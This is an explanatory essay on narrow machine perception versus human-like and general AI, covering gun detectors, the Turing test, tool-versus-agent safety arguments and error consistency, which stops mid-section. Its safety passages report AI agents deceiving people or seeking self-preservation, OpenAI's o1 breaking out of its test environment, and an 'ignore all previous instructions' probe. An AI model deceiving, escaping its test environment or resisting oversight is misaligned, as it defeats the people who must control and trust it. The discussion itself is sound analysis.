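# Special-purpose machine perception and human-like AI

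## What separates a detector from a machine that thinks like a person?

Machine perception is the use of computers to draw information about the world from sensors such as cameras, microphones and medical scanners. A special-purpose detector reports whether one defined kind of thing is present, such as a tumour in a scan, a gun in security footage or a pedestrian in front of a car. A general-purpose model learns from broad data, and users can ask it to do many tasks, including detection.

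*Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (Yuille and Kersten, 2026) dates the rise of computer vision and the study of human sight to the late 1970s, when researchers got enough computing power to test their theories. Both fields wanted to know how to get information about the world from images, but most computer vision researchers had limited interest in how people do it. Since then, designers have been able to try to reproduce human perception and reasoning, or to build an instrument that finds one kind of thing by whatever means work, much as aeroplane designers achieved flight without flapping wings.

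### From sensor to action

Gun detection on security cameras is a good worked example because one research team published nearly every setting of its system. In *Distributed Intelligent Video Surveillance for Early Armed Robbery Detection*, Fernandez-Testa and Salcedo (2024) describe a detector they built in Bolivia for robberies, which often last about a minute.

A camera delivers frames, each a grid of brightness values. A small computer next to the camera corrects the brightness and contrast and separates moving regions from the static background.

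The next step is to find features, which are patterns in those numbers that help tell one object from another. Engineers once chose features by hand. A classic edge detector, for example, slides a small filter across the image and keeps the places where the response is strong. A neural network, a program made of layers of adjustable weights, instead learns its features from labelled examples. Fernandez-Testa and Salcedo started from 9,720 images. About 7,000 contained guns or knives, and the other 2,641 contained objects that look a bit like them: forks, remote controls, mobile phones, books and toothbrushes. The look-alikes matter as much as the weapons because the network also has to learn which objects aren't weapons.

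For each frame the trained network (a version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors) outputs a location for any suspected weapon and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Single frames are unreliable, though. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, gives the example of a fire detector that fires on clouds and steam, and its remedy is to require confirmation over several frames. The Bolivian system does this with a running sum over the last six:

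$$\text{momentum}(t)=\sum_{i=0}^{5} q(t-i)\cdot 0.5^{\,i}$$

Here $q(t-i)$ is the score from $i$ frames ago, so each frame counts half as much as the one after it. For guns, the sum has to exceed 1.05. No single frame can score above 1, so one frame can never trigger the system alone. An object that scores 0.65 in every frame passes the threshold on the third frame, but one that stays at 0.5 never does, because its sum levels off at about 0.98. For knives the threshold is only 0.7, so a single frame that scores above that is enough.

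On staged videos with replica guns, the best version of this pipeline reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.48 with brightness and contrast correction alone. That version included several changes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the summing.

When the sum crosses the threshold, the camera unit raises an alert and sends a clip to a server. A second network on the server classifies the sequence of frames as a robbery or a normal scene. The system sends a WhatsApp message to the contact list only if this network classifies the scene as a robbery.

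Some American schools require a human reviewer to confirm or reject an alert before anyone acts on it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes how the district uses Omnilert, a commercial gun detector. The software generates an alert when an object appears to match the characteristics of a firearm. Trained safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, which is supposed to end the matter. Principals also receive the alerts, for awareness. Reviewers can look at more than the frame that triggered the alert. Omnilert's *Human Foundation of AI Gun Detection Systems* recommends examining the video clip as well as the still image, and Education Week (2025) reports that reviewers at VOLT, another vendor, watch a few seconds before and after the flagged moment.

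### Counting hits and errors

A detector's target is the thing it is meant to find. An alert is the detector's report, right or wrong, that a target is present. A target that produces no alert is a miss, and an alert when no target is present is a false alarm.

The robbery classifier on the Bolivian server supplies realistic numbers. Fernandez-Testa and Salcedo give it a false-negative rate of 0.13 and a false-positive rate of 0.11. For 100 clips of robberies and 100 of ordinary scenes, that works out as follows:

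| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery (target present) | 87 correct alerts | 13 misses | 100 |
| Normal scene (no target) | 11 false alarms | 89 correctly ignored | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that produce an alert, here 87 out of 100, or 0.87. Specificity is the share of non-targets that produce no alert, here 0.89. Neither figure means much alone, since a detector that alerted on every clip would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero.

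Everything in the table also depends on what counts as the target. The network beside the camera detects weapons and the one on the server detects robberies, so an alert triggered by an armed guard outside a bank would be correct from the first network but a false alarm from the second.

The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alert, and whoever runs the system can usually move it. Raising it shifts clips from the "alert" column to the "no alert" column in both rows, which means fewer false alarms and more misses. ROC's *How AI Gun Detection Works* (2026), a vendor's page, is candid about this: with a low threshold operators drown in alerts about phones and tools, and with a high one real guns get through. The company's advice is to tune each site separately. Tuning only trades one kind of error for the other, however. To reduce both, the developer needs scores that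 separate guns from phones more cleanly in the first place. (Half the clips in the table are robberies, which is true of no real street, and the rarity of targets has a large effect on how many alerts turn out to be correct.)

### What a person does with the same scene

A person who glances at the same footage starts with the overall scene. *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, a review of research on attention, describes experiments in which people saw a scene for 20 to 100 milliseconds. They could report its gist, such as "outdoors", but missed most of the details. The overall scene then helps people recognise the objects in it. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports that people recognise a car more easily on a road than on a lake, and that some objects too degraded to identify in isolation become easy to recognise once their surroundings are visible. In *Scene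 consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) note that later researchers criticised the first experiments on this effect, which used line drawings, and had trouble replicating them. Markov and Võ still hold that people rely on context to fill gaps in what they see.

People also go beyond naming objects. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) lists five things that people infer from a scene without seeing them directly: what objects are for, how they will behave physically, what the people present intend, what caused what, and what each person stands to gain. For example, a man pointing a dark object at a cashier may differ very little in shape from a man handing her his phone, even though their intentions are very different.

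In October 2025, Omnilert flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The Baltimore Banner reports that the state's inspector general for education traced the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held something near hip level. A bystander would have seen the hand too, but would also have seen a teenager sitting with his teammates outside their school.

Even so, people are not better than machines at every visual task. Yuille and Kersten point out that human vision evolved for survival, not for finding tumours in computed tomography images. People who are attending to something else can also fail to notice a gorilla in the room, while a program that checks every region of every frame would not miss it.

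### Breadth is one choice and human-likeness another

The gun detector does far fewer things than a person, and it does them differently. These are separate differences, so a machine with a wide range of abilities need not work roughly as people do. They are easy to confuse because they so often occur together.

Some of the confusion comes from how researchers define general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses human cognition as its standard because humans are the only existing example. It tests AI systems for the specific abilities that psychologists find in people, because a system might solve a general task by some compensating trick. Its single score therefore reflects both how much a system can do and how closely its abilities match ours. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also borrow ten faculties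 from psychology, including perception and social cognition. But they measure what a system accomplishes and stay neutral on how, and they expect artificial systems to have cognitive processes that humans lack. Their approach seems cleaner because it allows for a machine that could match people on all ten faculties without resembling them in any other way.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues, who define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This is separate from how well it performs any given task, so a narrow system can be extremely good. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of programs that predict the structure of proteins. It also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider "narrow or general" too crude and propose five levels. Their objection is fair, and the two-way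 split below is a simplification.

Human-likeness needs more care, because the word covers three different things.

A system can have the same inputs as a person. A camera that records visible light qualifies, roughly. A laser scanner does not.

A machine can resemble a person in how it processes information. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a vision system from the algorithm that achieves it and the hardware that runs the algorithm, a scheme Yuille and Kersten still use. People and machines can share the goal of finding objects in images while using different algorithms and entirely different hardware. Their processing is alike to the degree that their algorithms are alike. The layered networks inside many detectors descend from models of the mammalian visual cortex, so even a gun detector may process images a little like a person does.

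A machine can also resemble a person by making the same errors. Comparing accuracy won't show this, because two observers can each be right 90% of the time and fail on entirely different pictures. Researchers therefore compare responses case by case, an approach that *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces to psychophysics of the 1960s. Two independent observers who are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases by chance. Error consistency measures agreement beyond that level, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. *LAION-C* (2025) found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models and people, so their errors overlap more than chance would produce but still differ widely. Some machine errors look bizarre to people. AI100's *Does it appear "building in how we think" works*, part of a 2021 Stanford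 study, mentions an object recogniser that mistook a bus for a banana after a single pixel was changed.

With those senses apart, the two choices give four combinations:

| | Human-like in some respect | Not modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Camera-only driving system (similar inputs) | Metal detector; lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses |
| **Broad** | Soar, a cognitive architecture (similar processing, by design) | Multimodal language model, which handles text and images (trained on human output, but not built on human cognition) |

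A car that drives using only cameras may resemble a human driver only in relying on vision. Yuille and Kersten describe cars from the early 1990s, built by Ernst Dickmanns and his collaborators, that could drive 1,000 kilometres on the autobahn. The cars' software detected the edges of the road and of other vehicles and fed them into equations from control theory. There is still disagreement about whether modern cars should use cameras alone or add lidar.

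A metal detector senses how metal disturbs an electromagnetic field, which no human can do. It can find a gun under a coat, which a camera can't do. Yet Fernandez-Testa and Salcedo note that such sensors have difficulty distinguishing weapons from phones and keys. Camera detectors also confuse guns with phones, but because their shapes are similar.

Soar belongs to a family of programs that "mimicked human cognition", according to *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). Laird (2022) describes its parts in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*. Perception feeds a working memory, which holds the current situation and the agent's goals. A store of procedures supplies possible next steps, a store of facts and experiences can be queried, and a motor module acts. The system selects one internal action, applies it, and repeats the cycle. Soar is broad in the sense that none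 of these parts is specific to a task, but an agent built on it still needs the knowledge for each job. Soar also differs from human cognition in some ways. Its working memory has no size limit, which Laird says makes complex agents easier to build but human short-term memory harder to model. ACT-R, a related architecture whose main purpose is to simulate people, confines working memory to a fixed set of slots.

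The multimodal language model is probably the machine most readers would call human-like, because it answers in fluent sentences. Its developers trained it on captioned images and large amounts of text. Yuille and Kersten credit such models with using commonsense knowledge about the world, which *Dark, Beyond Deep* found largely missing from computer vision in 2020. They also call the models black boxes whose failures are hard to interpret. Fluent answers are not evidence of human-like processing or errors, but they do mean that a user can show the model a frame from a security camera and ask whether anyone in it is holding a gun, so the model competes directly with the detector.

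## Should AI imitate human thinking or do one job well?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game", now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If judges can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing wanted to give researchers a concrete goal instead of an endless debate about whether machines can be intelligent, and some early AI researchers made passing the test their long-term aim.

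### The flight analogy

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, wanted the field to drop that target. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers made rapid progress on flight only after they stopped copying birds.
2. Critics call specialised programs "brittle", but this only means that a program does its intended job and no other, which nobody holds against any other machine.
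3. Useful programs are valuable for their lack of humanity. The world already has plenty of people.
4. So AI should build machines that extend human abilities, and should stop judging them by their resemblance to us.

Hayes and Ford think it made sense for the early imitators to copy as much of the bird as possible and find out which parts mattered, since nobody knew how birds stayed up. Otto Lilienthal's gliders had wings and tails based on bird anatomy. The Wright brothers instead split the problem into lift, power-to-weight ratio, lateral stability and the control of pitch and yaw, and solved these one at a time with the help of box kites and launch catapults. Engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial wings, and only then could anyone recognise a gull's wing as an airfoil.

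This history supports abandoning imitation once a field has a theory like aerodynamics to replace it. Hayes and Ford propose computer science as that theory, but it's a weak candidate for perception. Aeronautical engineers can calculate a wing's lift before building it, whereas no theory lets the developers of a gun detector calculate which harmless objects the network will mistake for guns, so they have to find out by testing. Dickmanns's self-driving cars are better evidence for Hayes and Ford's view, since the cars drove long distances without any attempt to copy a driver's mind.

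Brittleness can mean failing at tasks outside a system's job or failing at the job itself, and specialisation excuses only the first. A robot mower doesn't need to prepare tax returns, but if it stops whenever the grass is wet, it has failed at mowing. The detector that flagged a student's hand at Kenwood High School also failed at its own job, which was to look for guns on a school camera.

The third premise, Hayes and Ford's claim that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless," seems too strong. Many buyers would want a machine that had a good security guard's judgement and could watch a hundred cameras without a break. Hayes and Ford could fairly reply that buyers would be paying for the inhuman stamina, but the judgement would still be the hard part to build.

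Their argument is also more about human-likeness than breadth. They point out that a dog would lose every imitation game yet clearly has a mind of some kind, and they would welcome a machine with a dog's abilities. Such a machine would have fairly broad abilities without being at all human-like. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about birds and still prefer a general-purpose model to a detector.

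### A machine passes the test

Hayes and Ford thought the Turing test was so hard that anyone who declared it an immediate research goal would probably not be taken seriously. Thirty years later, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that two language models had passed it.

In Jones and Bergen's experiment, an interrogator sent text messages to two witnesses at once, a person and a machine, for up to five minutes and then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds. After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

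The study tested three language models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The basic prompt was an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, with some background such as recent news. GPT-4.5 and Llama were also tested with a longer prompt that gave them the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly answers in fewer than five words, doesn't know much about the world and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The software delayed every machine's messages by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

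The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

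Hayes and Ford had objected that a machine passes the test when judges fail to find a difference, which may only mean that the judges weren't clever enough. Jones and Bergen have a fairly good answer. Their interrogators usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, so they weren't guessing at random. In both groups, interrogators also chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over the real person significantly more often than chance, which is more than a failure to find a difference.

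Still, five minutes with an untrained interrogator is a fairly easy test. Interrogators did best when they made a strange remark or tried an instruction like "ignore all previous instructions", but few did. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert judges and rewards for correct answers.

The experiment also supports one of Hayes and Ford's main complaints, that the test rewards "an artificial con artist". They had described a contest winner that made deliberate typing errors and then corrected them at human speed. Similarly, GPT-4.5 won half as often without instructions to act ignorant and write tersely. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they tended to be right when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

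The broader success of these models is harder to reconcile with Hayes and Ford's argument. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing by predicting text, and the resulting model has a very wide range of uses. The claim that progress begins when imitation ends looks wrong for language. But the model imitates what people write, not necessarily how they think as they write it, and few customers want it to pass for human. They want it because it answers in seconds and draws on more knowledge than any one person has. The persona that won the Turing test would make a bad assistant. So Hayes and Ford were largely right about what makes a program useful, even though imitation turned out to be a good way to train one.

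### Replacing workers or strengthening them

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that a machine that imitates people may be bad for them even if it is useful. If a machine does what a worker already does, her employer can manage without her, so she loses bargaining power, and people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too. A machine that lets her do something new makes her more valuable, and she can insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson argues that markets produce too many machines that replace workers and too few that let them do new things. If this continues, most people could end up without power or any means of regaining it, which is the trap of the title.

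Brynjolfsson gives several reasons for the imbalance. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a human example proves that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. American tax law also favours capital over labour. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from labour and 20% on long-term capital gains.

He also thinks imitating humans can create only limited value. If Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pottery, but they would still have treated disease with incense and chanting. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

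Brynjolfsson's argument is weakest in its step from "human-like" to "substitute". He uses "human-like" for machines that can do what people do, which is different from sharing their inputs, processing or errors. Software that reads mammograms may process images in a way no radiologist would recognise and still replace radiologists at that task. A hospital could also use a program that reasoned just like a radiologist as a second reader and keep its radiologists. Brynjolfsson accepts that most technologies both replace and augment workers, and that much depends on how employers deploy them.

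Erik Brynjolfsson's evidence suggests that an AI's breadth threatens workers more than its likeness to humans. By his count, reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, so a tool that only reads mammograms leaves the radiologist the other 26. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found none in which machine learning could do every task. A general-purpose model that can attempt many of those tasks is a closer substitute for the whole worker, even if it works nothing like a human.

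### What people learn from one example

Brynjolfsson concedes that specialised technologies fail on unexpected problems, which human-like intelligence handles well. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) offer an explanation in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. People can learn a new concept from one or a few examples and then use it for tasks they have never tried. The paper argues that they can do this because they build causal models, which are internal accounts of what produced the things they see. A system that only learns which patterns go with which labels needs far more data and adapts badly when the task changes. On this argument, designers who want human flexibility should aim for machines with the same ingredients, including a basic grasp of physics, an understanding of other people's goals and the ability to combine familiar parts into new wholes.

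Lake's team uses Frostbite as its main example, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network learned the game from the pixels on the screen and the score. After the equivalent of 924 hours of play, it reached less than 10% of the score of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but they also needed a lot of practice. After two hours, the version that eventually reached 83% was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two members of the team watched two minutes of expert play online and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice, in what the team calls an informal experiment.

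They also expected the original network to fail if someone changed the colours of the objects or asked for the lowest possible score. A person could adopt the new goal at once. Hayes and Ford's defence doesn't cover brittleness to a change of colours, because the game is still Frostbite.

Lake and colleagues also had a working alternative for a smaller problem, recognising handwritten characters. Their program represents a character as a series of pen strokes, roughly the way it was written. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it could pick out others about as well as people could, and better than the convolutional networks it was compared with. By comparison, the standard set of handwritten digits supplies 6,000 training images for each digit. The program handles only handwritten characters, which makes it at least as narrow as a gun detector, so human-like processing can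 evidently improve a narrow tool without making it broad. That could be valuable where examples of the target are scarce. Fernandez-Testa and Salcedo needed thousands of images of weapons, whereas a person could probably learn to recognise an unusual gun from one.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the Frostbite comparison was unfair, because the human player arrives with years of experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. This is a good reply, but it establishes only that a learner needs prior knowledge, not where that knowledge should come from. General-purpose models have since absorbed a great deal of it from text and images, and they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, although their developers didn't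 build in a theory of physics or psychology. Lake and colleagues had allowed for something like this when they wrote that future networks might learn such abilities. It is still unclear how closely what these models have learned resembles a human causal model.

They also call AI that takes no inspiration from people "perfectly reasonable", and they recommend studying human solutions mainly for tasks people are good at. Machines were already better at combing through financial or weather data. By that standard, the case for imitating people is fairly good for detecting guns and pedestrians, which people recognise easily, but much weaker for detecting tumours in CT images.

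### Predicting and correcting a machine

People who supervise a machine need some idea of when it will go wrong. People predict one another by inferring goals and beliefs from behavior. Someone who watches an expert play Frostbite, for example, learns that the birds are dangerous from the way the player avoids them. If a machine reasoned as people do, its supervisors could predict it in the same way and correct it more easily. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) makes a version of this argument and applies it especially to medicine, self-driving cars and legal decisions.

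Banerjee's short conference paper offers no experiment to support its claim. A serious problem is that a machine that reasons like its supervisor will probably share some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose that a detector and a human reviewer are each right in 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of the machine's errors. If they always fail on the same cases, both are wrong in 10%, and the reviewer catches none of the machine's errors, despite finding its human-like reasoning easy to understand.

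A human manner is also a poor guide to how a machine works. The persona prompt doubled the rate at which people took GPT-4.5 for a person, without changing its underlying network. Some machines are predictable without resembling us. Anyone can calculate by hand when the running sum in the Bolivian robbery detector will cross its threshold from the scores that go into it, though the network that produces those scores is much harder to predict.

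Banerjee is more persuasive on the limits of the flight analogy. Well-understood physical laws govern flight and provide a clear test of success, which is whether the machine flies. Intelligence, by contrast, involves goals, values and contexts, and people want AI to be safe, comprehensible and fair as well as effective. Banerjee therefore recommends human-like reasoning where people have to understand the machine or work with it, unfamiliar designs where those perform better, and hybrids of the two. This recommendation is hard to object to, partly because it doesn't specify which jobs call for which approach.

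The point about values is a stronger objection to a general-purpose adviser than to a detector. Whether a scan shows a tumour is almost as definite a question as whether an aeroplane stays up. Values still matter when setting the detector's threshold, because somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. But a hospital can make that decision for a detector that has no human-like reasoning.

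### The safety case for tools, and the pressure against it

Some researchers favour tools because they fear that broad, highly capable systems acting on their own could do catastrophic harm. If people can get most of the benefits from systems that only perform bounded tasks or provide information, they have little reason to take that risk.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues against the assumption that very capable AI must be a single mind with goals. He thinks writers on the subject borrowed this picture from an idealised model of human decision-makers. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from the fact that researchers and engineers develop AI systems, which then perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so developers can automate it bit by bit. Automated development could then supply a new service for whatever task comes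 up, so the collection would be general even if each service were narrow. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of such a system rather than its centre.

In his slides on *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler calls the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The description fits less well now that developers sell single models that do many jobs. His argument still shows that society could have broad capabilities without any one broadly capable agent.

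In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that we should close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose, and build powerful tools instead. He worries about the combination of these properties. For example, a tumour detector could outperform every radiologist without being autonomous or general.

"Scientist AI", which Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), often appears alongside these proposals, but it would need much broader knowledge than a narrow tool. Their concern is agency, the capacity to plan and act in pursuit of goals. They cite scenarios and experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had given them, such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would lack this agency. It would help scientists with research, including research on AI safety, and serve as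 a guardrail against agents that other developers build. Because helping with science in general requires very broad knowledge, the proposal limits the system's ability to act rather than the range of its knowledge. A system with narrow knowledge can still act on its own, as would one that recognized only guns and locked a school's doors whenever it detected one.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that tools will stay tools. He takes his definition from Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for tools. A tool works out the best action and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries out the action.

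Gwern's economic argument is that people slow machines down. If a human step takes up a share $h$ of the total time, then speeding up everything else can never make the whole process faster than

$$\text{maximum speed-up}=\frac{1}{h}$$

In his example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. Similarly, if a gun detector takes one second and a human reviewer takes 19, $h$ is 0.95, and even an instantaneous detector would make the process only about 5% faster. Removing the reviewer would make it 20 times faster, which is tempting if a robbery lasts a minute. People can also come to add more errors than they remove. In Gwern's example of computer-assisted chess, humans at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

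Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. And a system that can choose which data to collect, or which parts of an input to focus on, learns more efficiently than one that can't. This argument relies on a very broad definition of action. Gwern counts a network's choice of where to look in an image, and by that standard some ordinary detectors are already a little agent-like. Aguirre and Bengio worry about actions in the outside world. A detector can get better at finding guns without being able to control doors or contact the police.

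The economic argument is stronger. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, adds that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because this makes business sense and users want it. But building agents may be unwise even if they sell. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption in some areas. Aguirre could accept Gwern's whole economic argument and conclude that voluntary restraint won't be enough.

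The same page claims that training for effectiveness tends to make models behave more like agents, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That evidence is about general-purpose models, and there's little reason to expect the same of a network that only scores images for guns. With a narrow detector, the pressure to be effective acts on the people who use it. An operator can remove the human reviewer to save time, or keep the reviewer but leave too little time to disagree. Gwern reports signs of the latter in the American drone programme, where operational pressure was slowly making human controllers' approval a formality.

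## Do machines see as people do, and does it help to make them more alike?

Researchers can measure how closely a machine's vision resembles a person's. They can also make the machine's vision more similar and test whether it then works better. Both kinds of experiment bear on the argument over imitation, but most use photographs of animals and everyday objects, and few use the footage or scans that detectors work on.

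### Shape, texture and shortcuts

The best-known test of likeness uses cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Robert Geirhos and his collaborators introduced it in 2018. They took 160 pictures as sources of shape and 48 as sources of texture, and used a style-transfer network to blend them into 1,280 images. Observers then sorted the results into 16 categories. If $N_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that match the shape and $N_{\text{texture}}$ counts those that match the texture, then

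$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People relied mostly on shape, whereas standard networks relied mostly on texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision encoders, the networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for other software to use, still favour texture. Using language to guide their training shifted them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift after training that imitates how human sight develops.

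*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with the test. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also hard for anyone to make out. In one, an elephant texture obscures the shape of a keyboard. The usual scoring also lets a network choose only among a few preselected categories. When Kim's team let networks choose from all the categories they had learned, they named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. So the test often records a preference between two answers that the network wouldn't otherwise have given. On a cleaner set, which presents shapes and textures separately, the same kinds of network recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they can evidently use both.

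Texture matters to developers of detectors because it can be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, show networks relying on backgrounds and even watermarks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images that many vision researchers use for training and testing. If one photographer supplied most of the pictures of a certain fish, the watermark would help a network identify that fish in the collection but not in the real world.

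Shortcuts therefore tend to fail under distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it processes in use. A new camera, another hospital or a change in the weather can cause it. Ideally, confidence would fall with accuracy, so that the threshold would hold back doubtful alerts. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested this on small multimodal models at set levels of visibility in fog and under water. At about two metres in fog, every model's accuracy had reached its floor. Three of the models still had an average internal confidence between 0.68 and 0.81, and the confidence they stated in words was higher, between 0.90 and 1.00. One other model's internal confidence did fall with its accuracy, but that model had also been underconfident in clear conditions. These were general-purpose models, and a gun detector might behave differently, but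 anyone who relies on a threshold should check whether confidence scores drop as image quality worsens.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine fail, often by changes too small for a person to see. In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a captioning model that, after such changes, labelled two bears as "two sheep in a field" and a parrot as a statue holding a bird. They attribute this weakness to the model's dependence on fine statistical details of the image. Some unaltered photographs also make machines fail. Researchers have collected these in a test set called ImageNet-A, on which people do better than machines.

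### Do machines and people fail on the same images?

Error consistency, introduced earlier as a measure of whether two observers err on the same cases, doesn't require anyone to know which cues the observers used. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) adapted it from an existing statistic, Cohen's kappa, in *Beyond accuracy*. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

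$$\text{expected agreement}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

For two observers who are each 90% accurate, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they in fact agree on 88% of images, then κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The table shows this example for 100 images.

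| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 84 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Only one right | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| κ | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

These observers fail together four times as often as independent ones would, though their κ of 0.33 may sound low. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if they differ, as when one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a chair.

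A high κ doesn't prove that two observers work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that take different steps but always produce the same list. A low κ is also hard to interpret, because a difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose a person is 90% accurate and a machine is 98% accurate. Even if the person also fails on every image the machine gets wrong, they agree on only 92% of images and κ is 0.31. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's κ with people necessarily approaches zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. Researchers therefore use difficult or distorted images, on which both people and machines make mistakes.

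In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks on such images. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second. On line drawings and cue-conflict images, κ between people and networks was close to zero. The networks shared more errors with one another than people did with one another. Another network, designed to resemble the primate visual system, made much the same errors as a standard one.

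*LAION-C* found higher values in 2025, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different images. The precise ranking of models is not very reliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* re-examined an older comparison of 52 networks and found that each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. It still supported the broader finding that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people.

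By 2026 this pattern had a few exceptions. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) had 45 models name objects from black silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people tested for comparison. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also shared people's errors about as much as people share one another's. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that human level. The test had only 80 images, so these scores are rough.

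All four exceptions were general-purpose models, but other general-purpose models of similar accuracy made errors that were much less human-like. Likeness also depended on the task, since models that grouped colours as people do didn't necessarily group objects that way. Neither accuracy nor a general-purpose design guarantees human-like errors, so a buyer who wants them would have to test for them on the job in question.

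### More accurate networks and the primate brain

For about a decade, researchers could hope that better computer vision would automatically produce better models of biological vision. As networks improved at recognising objects, their internal activity also predicted more accurately how neurons in monkeys' brains respond to images. Linsley and colleagues argue from three datasets that this trend has stopped.

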